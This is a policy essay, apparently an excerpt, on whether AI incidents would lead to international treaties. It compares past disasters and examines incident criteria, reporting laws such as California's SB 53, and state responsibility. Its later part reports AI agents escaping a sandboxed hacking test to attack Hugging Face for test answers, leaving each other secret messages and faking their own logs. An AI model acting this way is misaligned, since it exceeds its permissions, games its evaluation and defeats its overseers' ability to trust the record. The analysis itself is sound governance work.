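The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 destroyed part of a reactor core but released very little radiation. About 140,000 people left the area, and the United States rewrote many of its safety rules. Three governments proposed a convention, but the result was only the guidelines that drafters used in 1986. The Option Space argues that no treaty followed because the harm stayed inside one country, which could fix the exposed failures by itself. It also says that other governments observed and learned but did not press for new agreements, which goes too far given the three governments' proposal.

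The nuclear industry responded faster than governments. By December 1979, American plant operators had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected its members' plants and compared their performance. After Chernobyl, operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators. The Option Space takes this as evidence that one warning shot can prepare the response to the next. The guidelines support the same conclusion, even though no treaty followed Three Mile Island in the next five years.

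The discovery of the ozone hole led to a much stronger treaty. Scientists had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Industry lobbied successfully against regulation for about ten years. British scientists reported the hole in May 1985, and states adopted the Montreal Protocol two years and four months later, in September 1987. The protocol required cuts in the production and use of CFCs, a heavier burden than either of the 1986 conventions imposed.

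The Option Space credits preparation, including the framework treaty and the substitutes DuPont expected to profit from. It also credits Secretary of State George Shultz, who found the science convincing and helped win over the Reagan administration, and Mostafa Tolba, who brokered the compromises as head of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which was running the negotiations.

The ozone case fits two of the seven conditions poorly. Attribution was incomplete, because scientists were still collecting the decisive measurements over Antarctica when delegates met in Montreal. Governments acted on a strong theory linking CFCs to ozone loss. No single state was responsible for the hole either, since many countries had made and used the chemicals. Governments can apparently reach a treaty without one state to blame when they agree on which activity to limit.

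COVID-19 did far more damage than any of these events, but the response took longer. Chinese authorities reported the first cases at the end of December 2019. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate a treaty in December 2021 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, almost five and a half years after the first report. The agreement has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States is not taking part. Members also left open how countries will share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens and what they will receive in return, a central question that an annex must settle before states can sign.

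COVID-19 harmed every country, and the WHO was already established and had a network of experts. But states disagreed about who should get vaccines, and the United States and China argued over whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory or spread from animals. The Option Space describes the dispute over the virus's origin as an important obstacle and contrasts it with Chernobyl, where the radioactive material clearly came from one reactor. It also notes that a long economic crisis overloaded institutions built for shorter emergencies. A disaster can evidently be so large that governments have little attention left for treaties.

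The response to SARS, an earlier epidemic, was stronger than the essay suggests. WHO members revised the International Health Regulations in 2005, a little over two years after the 2003 outbreak. The Option Space treats this as a change to an existing framework, not a new treaty, but the regulations are legally binding, so the revision meets the first of the four measures. Members revised them again in 2024, about a year before they adopted the Pandemic Agreement. Amending a binding instrument may be the quickest route when one already exists and its members can change it without a long ratification process. That route was not available under the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 2015.

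### When a private company causes the damage

Private companies develop most advanced AI systems, so disasters involving private companies are a closer comparison than Chernobyl. On 18 March 1967, the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall with about 120,000 tonnes of crude oil aboard. The oil polluted beaches in Britain and France, and the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil.

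It was hard to say which state was responsible for the ship. It flew the Liberian flag, its owner was based in Bermuda, an American oil company had chartered it, and the cargo was for BP. British officials had to wait until a sister ship called at Singapore to serve their claim against the owner there. The law was also unclear on whether a coastal state could act against a foreign ship outside its waters.

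The United Nations shipping agency, now called the International Maritime Organization, set up a legal committee to deal with both problems. On 29 November 1969, two years and eight months after the accident, states adopted two binding conventions in Brussels. One allowed coastal states to intervene on the high seas against a serious threat of oil pollution. The other made shipowners liable for pollution damage, up to a limit, without proof of fault, and required most large oil carriers to have insurance. Both entered into force in 1975.

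No state took responsibility for the *Torrey Canyon* accident, so governments made shipowners liable instead. They could do this partly because the pollution was easy to see, the ship was easy to identify, and tankers have to call at foreign ports, where officials can check their insurance papers.

The Bhopal disaster had a very different result. On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. India sued Union Carbide in the United States, but an American court sent the case back to India, and the company settled in 1989 for $470 million.

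Governments did change some of their own rules. *Toxic Chemicals* (Tolba, 1987) mentions a US programme to tell communities about toxic chemicals nearby and involve them in emergency planning. But no treaty followed within a few years. The closest was a convention on preventing major industrial accidents, which the International Labour Organization adopted in June 1993, eight and a half years after the leak.

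Bhopal killed many more people in its first days than Chernobyl did in its first few months (about 30), so the number of deaths is a poor guide to whether a treaty will follow. The gas stayed in India. The company's foreign ownership gave India a reason to go to court in America, but it did not make other governments fear for their own populations.

### The plan to copy the 1986 conventions

The best test of whether the Chernobyl response would transfer to another industry came 36 days after states adopted the two nuclear conventions. On 1 November 1986, a warehouse belonging to the chemical company Sandoz caught fire near Basel in Switzerland, and water from the firefighting washed pesticides and other chemicals into the Rhine. The Environmental Emergencies Centre describes a toxic red plume 70 kilometres long that reached France, Germany and the Netherlands and killed hundreds of thousands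 of fish.

The warning failures resembled those after Chernobyl in April. Tolba wrote that Swiss authorities did not immediately know which officials to contact in France and West Germany. Incompatible alarm systems delayed the response, and families who spoke Italian or Turkish heard broadcast warnings in German. A roughly 15-year-old agreement on Rhine pollution proved useless.

Watanabe reported in 1987 that UNEP had proposed conventions on chemical accidents modelled on the two nuclear ones. Tolba's package included duties to notify and assist, and a programme to inform people about the chemicals near their homes. He knew he had little time, because he put the usual "half-life" of media interest in an environmental disaster at four weeks. He thought the world had almost forgotten Sandoz by March 1987.

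The proposal should have done well by most of the seven conditions. The pollution was visible, came from a known source and had crossed several borders. Switzerland was willing to negotiate. Diplomats already had a text that more than 60 states had just helped to write, and Tolba was about to complete the ozone negotiations through the same organisation.

Governments were still slow. On 24 February 1987, a member of the House of Lords asked whether Britain supported Tolba's package. The government replied that it supported the objectives but considered it premature to judge the proposals before UNEP's Governing Council had received the details (Hansard, 1987). It added that the European Community had already agreed similar measures in the 1982 Seveso Directive, named after an Italian chemical accident. It also said that several international bodies had taken an interest and that states still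 had to decide where to do the work.

This answer suggests two reasons for the delay. Several wealthy countries already had regional rules, so a global treaty would have given them less than the nuclear conventions had. Chemical accidents also had no equivalent of the IAEA, so governments in 1987 had to choose a forum first, whereas in May 1986 they knew at once where to negotiate.

They eventually chose the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose members are mainly in Europe, North America and Central Asia. Its secretariat submitted the *Draft Convention on the Transboundary Impacts of Industrial Accidents* (1990) in July 1990, almost four years after the fire. States adopted the convention in March 1992, and it entered into force on 19 April 2000, thirteen and a half years after the fire.

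The UNECE convention clearly resembles the 1986 nuclear conventions. Its parties later agreed on procedures under which UNECE provides standard forms for early warnings, further information and requests for assistance. UN Today reports that Moldova and Ukraine have used the system during a pollution incident on the Dniester river. Unlike its nuclear models, the convention also requires states to take measures to prevent accidents.

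Two parts of Tolba's plan survived in a regional treaty. The local information programme became UNEP's APELL, a voluntary programme that the convention's preamble, as reproduced by InforMEA, mentions as one of its influences. No global pair of conventions on chemical accidents emerged, and India, where the worst chemical accident happened, is not a member of UNECE.

### The cases side by side

The table shows whether each of the eight events met the seven conditions. The entries are judgements, and "partly" means the evidence is mixed. Times run from the event, or from its first public report, to the adoption of a text.

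| Event | Institution | Attribution | Cross-border harm | Aligned politics | Ready solution | Visible | State answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Torrey Canyon*, 1967 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Two binding conventions, 2 years 8 months |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Non-binding guidelines, 5 to 6 years |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | No | Related binding convention, 8 years 6 months |
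| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Binding protocol, 2 years 4 months |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two binding conventions, 153 days |
| Sandoz, 1986 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding regional convention, 5 years 4 months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Slight | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Non-binding plan, 195 days |
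| COVID-19, 2019 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Binding agreement with an unfinished annex, 5 years 5 months |

Chernobyl is the only event that meets all seven conditions and the only one that led to a binding text within two years. When other disasters in this group led to a treaty, it typically took two to five years. Someone who knew only about Chernobyl would expect a much faster response than the other disasters justify.

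Cross-border harm is the condition most consistently linked to a binding agreement. Every event that did serious damage in several countries eventually led to one, although the Sandoz treaty was only regional. None of the three events that did little or no damage abroad led to one within eight years. Visibility cannot explain the differences because all eight events were visible, but that may only be because hidden disasters do not become famous enough to appear in the table. Having a state that answers for the disaster seems helpful but not essential, since the *Torrey Canyon* and the ozone hole led to strong treaties without one.

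Having a draft ready matters less than the events of 1986 might suggest. Diplomats took more than five years to reach agreement after Sandoz, even though they had two finished conventions to copy. They took half as long after the *Torrey Canyon*, with no draft on either problem. In that case, a single body dealt with the issue and the interests of coastal states were clear. A draft probably saves months once governments have decided to negotiate in a particular forum, but it does not bring about that decision.

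Political alignment fits the outcomes best, but it also deserves the most suspicion. Saying that interests were aligned in 1986 because states signed, and were not aligned in 2015 because the Swiss amendment failed, only restates the result. A forecast based on alignment needs evidence from before the negotiation ends, such as what the most important states would lose under an agreement. The Swiss amendment's failure was predictable from that evidence, because the country with the most reactors expected to have to close some of them.

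The conditions also overlap. In 1986, the IAEA was the institution and had also written the ready text. Cross-border harm helps produce political alignment, and a state that hides an accident makes it both less visible and harder to attribute. With seven overlapping conditions and only eight cases, no statistical method could separate the conditions' effects.

The cases are not a fair sample either. The Option Space chose its examples partly because they are well documented and often mentioned in debates about AI, and it calls its findings "a rough map of what might matter, not a predictive model". The cases with private operators are also famous, two of them partly because of the treaties that followed. Many lesser-known spills, leaks and outbreaks led to no agreement, and a sample that included them would probably make a treaty look less likely.

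## Whether the harm would be seen, cross borders and be traced to AI

Chernobyl met three of the seven conditions (visibility, attribution and cross-border harm) largely because of how radioactive material behaves. On the morning of 28 April 1986, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl. Staff first suspected their own reactor, but other stations in Scandinavia were also detecting raised radiation. The fallout contained caesium-134, which pointed to a reactor because it builds up in reactor fuel over months and hardly forms in a bomb. It also contained iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the release had to be recent. Meteorologists could then trace the winds of the previous days back towards Soviet territory.

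Sweden detected the fallout from Chernobyl and traced it to the Soviet Union without Soviet help, and a government that doubted the Swedish readings could take its own. AI leaves no similar residue for other governments to measure. Someone has to notice the harm, show that an AI system helped cause it, identify the system and its operator, and then convince a government that may not want to believe it.

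### Four steps from harm to proof

A blackout is hard to miss, but a gradual rise in fraud or in hospital admissions for delusions can look like ordinary variation. The people best placed to notice harm may also see only part of what happened, which *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls "detection asymmetry". A developer may see its model helping a user with a weapon but not what the user does afterwards, while hospitals and police may see the injuries but not the conversation. The developer usually has the earlier warning but the weakest incentive to report it.

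Showing that AI was a cause normally means asking whether the harm would have happened without it. In one case that Gomez and colleagues examined, Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. If he did consult a chatbot, it might have saved him weeks of work or told him nothing new.

Doctors cannot say which individual cancers Chernobyl caused, but governments did not need to know that in 1986 because they could measure the contamination itself. With AI, there is often nothing to measure that would link the system to the injury.

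*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law article, addresses the third step, identification. It imagines two FBI agents following a trail of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Some of the AI agents run on Qwen, a family of Chinese models. These agents have consulted a network-mapping service, which claims that its own AIs only relay what users provide. An AI in the chain that identified itself as a version of Claude approved a routing. The name is weak evidence of which model it was, because an operator can instruct a model to give any name.

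*How to Count AIs* distinguishes two kinds of identity that the law would need: "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human or company, and "thick" identity, which separates one AI agent from another. Thick identity is difficult to establish because agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and a single agent may combine several models. Thin identity matters more for a treaty, since governments need to know whose company or citizen was involved before they can ask which state should answer for it. Open-weight models make even thin identity hard to establish, because anyone can run a copy and the original developer has no record of what the copy does.

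The last step is proof, where an AI incident differs most from fallout. Most of the evidence consists of logs on the computers of the developer, the operator or the victim. Another government cannot collect its own sample, as it can with fallout, so it has to ask for the logs and trust that nobody has altered them. The logs may also contain trade secrets, personal data or details of security weaknesses. If the developer is American and the doubting government is Chinese, or the reverse, neither side has much reason to cooperate. Such disputes can last for years, as the one over the origin of COVID-19 has.

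### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested how well a set of rules could pick out the AI incidents that deserve an international response. They started with 27 possible considerations from AI regulation and from fields such as public health, finance and aviation, and reduced them to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

1. **AI causation.** Was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor?
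2. **Scope.** Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, as many do for military uses?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or did its developer lose control of it?
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that they belong together?
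5. **Harm.** Has a recognised type of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale of severity?
6. **Cross-border spread.** Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. **Irreversibility.** Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly avoided incident expose a weakness that other systems or countries share?

An incident that meets the third criterion calls for immediate international coordination, even if no one has been harmed yet. Other incidents normally "escalate" only if they involve both severe harm and cross-border spread. A lesser incident can lead to an "alert", which means countries should share information or offer support, and the assessor discards the rest.

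The researchers applied the criteria to ten documented incidents. Five escalated, two produced alerts and three dropped out.

| Incident | Result | Main reason or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Meets the immediate escalation criterion |
| Users of xAI's Grok make sexualised images of real people | Escalate | Severe only when assessed together |
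| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves a database exposed | Alert | Near miss with little actual harm |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Severe only when assessed together |
| A coding agent publicly targets a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert | Operator and model unknown |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| Israeli military reportedly uses AI to select targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
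| OpenAI allegedly fails to report a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard | AI was a possible means of detection, not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-generated fake news | Escalate | Pattern, cross-border spread and irreversibility |
| A Russian network plants disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, cross-border spread and irreversibility |

The espionage campaign was the easiest to classify because each criterion had a fairly clear answer. It had an identifiable actor, a sequence of events and several target countries, and Anthropic had detected that its own product was being used.

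The images and the psychological harm were much harder to assess. Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak, but an assessor might rate a single image only level 2 or 3. When a chatbot user is distressed, nobody can usually tell whether one conversation caused it. Both cases escalated only because the fourth criterion let the researchers group many small harms with a common cause and judge their combined severity.

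Even this success is doubtful. Gomez and colleagues say the grouped harms were severe enough to escalate, but they also report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the framework had no way to add those scores together. The decision to escalate therefore seems to rest partly on the researchers' view that the harm was obviously serious, which was supported by how regulators reacted. Governments that disagreed would not have to accept the result.

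Without evidence that AI played a part, the ricin case fails the first criterion. If a company's logs showed that a model had given real help with the weapon, it would move to the third criterion and be escalated immediately.

The ten incidents were chosen to cover different kinds of risk and were assessed by the people who designed the framework, so they cannot show how many AI incidents go undetected. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some of them differently. The incidents are more useful for showing where detection fails. A trigger for action depends on agreed definitions of harm, and both depend on someone having the data. Radiation monitoring already had detectors and standard units in 1986, so diplomats could concentrate on the trigger. For AI, they would also have to work on the data and the definitions, which are still incomplete.

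### What reporting laws would catch

Several governments now require AI developers to report serious incidents. Gomez and colleagues compared these laws with their own criteria and found four design patterns that leave incidents undetected. Three concern the threshold for reporting: the law requires a report only after harm is confirmed, applies the threshold to each incident separately, or uses a legal test that developers cannot apply in practice.

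California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to companies that train the most computationally demanding models. The text, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, makes developers report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
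- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 people to be killed or badly hurt, or more than $1 billion in property losses. These are the law's best-known thresholds, but they apply directly to only one of the four kinds of incident. For the two kinds that involve stolen weights or loss of control, a single injury can be enough.

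In another respect, the law is narrower than Gomez and colleagues suggest. They cite a definition in its whistleblower provisions, which covers a theft of weights if it damages property. But a separate definition governs developers' reports, and it leaves out property damage. If a thief copied a model's weights and used them to empty bank accounts, the developer would not have to report the theft itself under the first heading unless somebody was hurt.

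Three of the four headings therefore apply only after harm has occurred. By contrast, the Early Notification Convention also requires a state to report a release that is only likely to reach its neighbours. The International Health Regulations go further and require notification of a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues argue that AI rules need similar early triggers when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. Stolen model weights are a good example, because nobody can recall the copies once they have spread.

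SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also requires the deaths or damage to arise from "a single incident". If a model contributed to 60 deaths in 60 unrelated conversations, no single incident would exceed the threshold of 50. Even 60 deaths in one incident might not qualify, because the model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A model that gave 60 patients the wrong drug dose would probably not meet any of these conditions.

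EU financial regulation handles repeated incidents better. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks and other financial firms must add together computer incidents with the same root cause. According to Gomez and colleagues, DORA's thresholds include more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients affected, disruption lasting over 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries and a cost above €100,000. A firm can check from its own records whether it has met these thresholds, and they are low enough to catch problems long before they become catastrophes.

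The EU's AI Act relies more on legal judgement. Its definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues read all of these as requiring harm, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. There is no numerical threshold for when harm to health becomes "serious". A developer would also have to work out which obligations apply and what a breach would look like in its data.

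Different AI systems also come under different parts of the Act. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the reporting rule in Article 73 covers systems classed as high-risk because of how people use them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. The code gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

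China has its own guidelines, which sort security incidents from generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity. An American state, the EU and China could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the same event was serious, a difficulty governments did not have when they compared radiation readings in 1986.

### Diffuse harm and borders

The fourth pattern that Gomez and colleagues identify is that reporting rules assume an incident has a start and an end, but some AI harms are what they call "standing conditions". In these, many people suffer a low level of harm all the time. Examples include psychological harm from chatbots and the gradual spread of false information.

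OpenAI estimates that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania. That figure includes people with symptoms whether or not ChatGPT harmed them, and any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are seriously ill for other reasons. To estimate the chatbot's contribution, researchers would have to compare similar people who use it differently, as epidemiologists did with smoking, and that can take years. Such research would not give governments a date on which they could say the disaster happened.

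Faults in a popular chatbot nearly always cross borders, whether they are trivial or grave, because the service is available in many countries from its first day. With nuclear accidents, the spread of fallout across borders distinguished those that endangered other countries, such as Chernobyl, from those that did not, such as Three Mile Island. Gomez and colleagues found that standing conditions meet their cross-border criterion permanently. An alarm triggered by that criterion would therefore never stop, but if meeting it triggers no response, the harm never registers.

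A better test is whether a country can deal with the harm alone, which is close to their sixth criterion. Individual governments responded to Grok's sexualised deepfakes after the images began to spread in December 2025, as Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, French authorities raided the Paris offices of the social network X, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the content. xAI then blocked sexualised deepfakes where they were illegal.

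Just Security blames the uncoordinated response on a lack of diplomatic channels and says that political will was not the problem, but it may have been part of the problem. Each government could ban the service or threaten the company within its own territory, and the company could change the product country by country. These measures gave only partial protection, since users elsewhere could still make images of anyone, but no government could have kept Chernobyl's fallout out of its territory. When states can protect their own populations even partly, they have less need of a treaty, much as Europe's regional rules made a global treaty less urgent after the Sandoz fire.

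The loss of ozone is the best example of diffuse harm leading to a strong treaty, because it was gradual and worldwide. British scientists had measured ozone over Antarctica since the 1950s. When the readings fell far below normal, they could therefore recognise the change and show it to others, which gave a long-running problem a clear date of discovery.

Gomez and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI, borrowed from banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. Regulators would look for an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm. They would first need to agree on common categories, then measure continuously, and only then set thresholds. OpenAI counts risk factors for mental illness, while Anthropic has studied what it calls "disempowerment potential". Anthropic found a severe form of this in fewer than one in 1,000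 of the Claude interactions it analysed, and it became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. These studies measure overlapping things at particular moments, so nobody can combine them into a baseline. The companies also hold most of the data needed for one.

### How the Hugging Face intrusion came to light

Some AI incidents leave much better evidence. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring software, which uses AI, had connected several warning signs. The intruder had entered through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

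The company had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It used AI agents to analyse them and reconstructed the timeline in hours instead of the usual days. It concluded that an autonomous AI system had run the whole attack. The safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

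Within days, Hugging Face knew that it had been harmed and that AI had done it. But it did not know which model was responsible, or even whether the attacker had used a company's hosted model or an open-weight one.

Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attacker was a group of its own agents. They had been taking an internal test of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

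OpenAI did not know at first that it was responsible, according to the company's account at a security conference, which Willison (2026) summarises in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. After an internal investigation, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

For an incident of this kind, attribution can be quick and convincing. The victim had detailed logs that could be compared with the developer's own. OpenAI's admission was also easier to believe because it was embarrassing. But the identification depended on a developer willing to come forward. If the agents had run on a downloaded open-weight model, there might have been no second set of records and no company to admit involvement. A hostile government running them would have had strong reasons to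 stay silent.

Legal requirements did not prompt the disclosure. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that OpenAI may have had no duty to report under California's law or similar laws in New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident the same way. Nobody had died or suffered physical injury, and the financial damage was limited. The only type of critical safety incident that does not require harm is one involving deception. Arnold and Llerena thought it uncertain whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and even harder to show that the incident demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

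California's emergency services office, which receives the reports, was firmer. One of its officials told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This strengthens the case that they deceived their developer, though the hack would still have to meet the law's other tests. It also shows a weakness of logs as evidence. Unlike the radioactive dust from Chernobyl, which could not alter a Swedish detector's readings, an AI agent with enough access may be able to change the record of what it did.

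OpenAI set limits on the outside investigation. The investigators examined 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. People who already trust the company may accept these limits, but a foreign government that suspected a cover-up would probably want the earlier weeks examined too.

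California may now lower its threshold. OpenAI itself has asked the state to widen the law to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September the governor ordered state agencies to recommend broader incident reporting, as Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, and on 18 November the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

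The change would come after several other cases. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. Mission Local also describes a Reuters report linking OpenAI to an incident in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. That incident crossed a border two months before the Hugging Face announcement, and OpenAI had not disclosed it.

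## Whether a state would answer for a private developer's accident

Even undisputed proof that a company's AI caused damage abroad would not make the company's government responsible for it. After Chernobyl, Swedish diplomats questioned the Soviet government, which owned the plant. Hugging Face reported the July attack to the local police because it did not yet know that OpenAI's models were behind it (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). OpenAI later called the earlier German incident a "misalignment" (Collins, *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, 2026). In both cases the obvious party to question was a company, which cannot negotiate a treaty.

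### Owners, licences and borders

Governments controlled nuclear material before a civilian industry existed, because the same material could be used in weapons. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies but required them to get a licence. The regulator could let construction begin with some technical questions unresolved, but it had to settle whether a plant was safe before letting it operate. In the Soviet Union, a ministry ran the plants itself. A private company ran the Fukushima plant, but the Japanese state had licensed it, so officials had records of the plant and the power to inspect it, and they shared the blame for the accident.

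AI has no comparable history of state control. Publicly funded universities did much of the early research, but in 2022 companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. The US government does not license them. A White House order of June 2026 favours voluntary cooperation with leading developers over mandatory licensing, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk.

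The European Union regulates more, but it doesn't require a licence either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, which gives its developer extra duties. The paper also points out that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, where outside regulators cannot see them. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from a model that OpenAI had not released. A government may therefore learn about an AI model only after an accident, whereas it would almost certainly know about a nuclear reactor on its territory.

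Location also affects whether a state would answer for an accident. A reactor stays in one country, but a model trained in Silicon Valley can be in use in Nairobi within seconds, according to a Völkerrechtsblog article on a proposed international AI organisation. The developer, the data centre and the customer may all be in different states. If the model is open-weight, someone unknown to the developer may be running a copy in yet another state.

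### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

The International Law Commission set out the general rules of state responsibility in 2001. Its articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as customary law, which binds states without their signing anything. A state is responsible for a wrongful act if the conduct is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations.

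Private conduct is not normally attributable to a state. The table lists the main exceptions and a separate ground, failure to prevent harm, under which the state is responsible for its own omission. The last column assumes that an American company's AI agent escaped during an internal test.

| Ground | What a claimant must show | Chernobyl | The escaped agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State organ (Article 4) | The actor is part of the government | Yes, a ministry ran the plant | No |
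| Delegated authority (Article 5) | The law gave a private body governmental powers, and it was using them | Not needed | No |
| Direction or control (Article 8) | The state instructed the actor or controlled the operation | Not needed | Only if the government ran the test |
| Adoption (Article 11) | The state accepted the conduct as its own | Not needed | Only if the government embraced the attack |
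| Failure to prevent | The state did not take reasonable care | Arguable | Arguable, and the most promising ground |

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) interprets "control" strictly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not attribute all their abuses to the United States, because that would have required effective US control of the operations in which the abuses happened. A defence contract with an AI company, or even a large government investment in one, would therefore not be enough to establish control.

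A state must do more than sympathize with a private act to adopt it as its own. Militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, and the ICJ treated the occupation as Iran's own act once Iranian leaders had approved it and decided to continue it. An AI equivalent would be a government that learned of an attack by a company's AI agent, praised the attack and kept the agent from being switched off.

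Lawyers could easily attribute the Chernobyl accident to the Soviet Union, but they could not readily identify a duty it had broken. A private AI developer's accident usually could not be attributed to a state, so the injured state would have to argue that the developer's government had been careless.

### The duty to prevent harm from one's territory

That argument goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail in British Columbia. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from its chimneys drifted across the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. A private company owned the smelter, but Canada agreed to arbitrate with the United States. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. It found Canada responsible and ordered controls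 on the smelter.

Canada paid $350,000 for the earlier damage under the arbitration agreement, and the tribunal awarded another $78,000. The case is encouraging for anyone who wants governments to answer for private companies, but Canada had agreed to arbitration, and the final decision came more than a decade after the complaints began.

Later cases turned this principle into a duty of care, which lawyers call due diligence:

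- **Corfu Channel (1949).** British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against other states' rights. It did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships.
- **Pulp Mills (2010).** Argentina complained about a Finnish company's mill on the Uruguayan side of a shared river. The ICJ said that due diligence includes enforcing suitable rules and monitoring private operators. It also said that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment if a project may do significant harm across a border.

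The ICJ found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform Argentina before authorising the mill, but Argentina failed to prove that the pollution breached Uruguay's other duties. The court granted only a declaration that Uruguay had been at fault, and the mill continued to operate. Due diligence requires a state to make a proper effort to prevent harm, so a state that does so is not liable merely because harm occurs. In a 2025 opinion on climate change, the ICJ confirmed that a state can be at fault for failing to regulate private companies' emissions.

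It is less clear how far the duty extends to software. The International Law Commission's separate articles on preventing cross-border harm, also from 2001, would require a state to authorise hazardous activities in advance, assess their risks and notify the states that might be harmed. But the articles cover only harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences". A blackout might qualify, but the theft of a database probably would not.

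A United Nations group of government experts addressed cyberattacks in 2015, recommending as a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful acts. Britain and Israel have since questioned whether a specific legal duty of this kind exists in cyberspace. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* argues more confidently that international law is technology-neutral and that due diligence standards can show what states and companies should do to prevent harm from AI.

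### An agent that shuts down a foreign power grid

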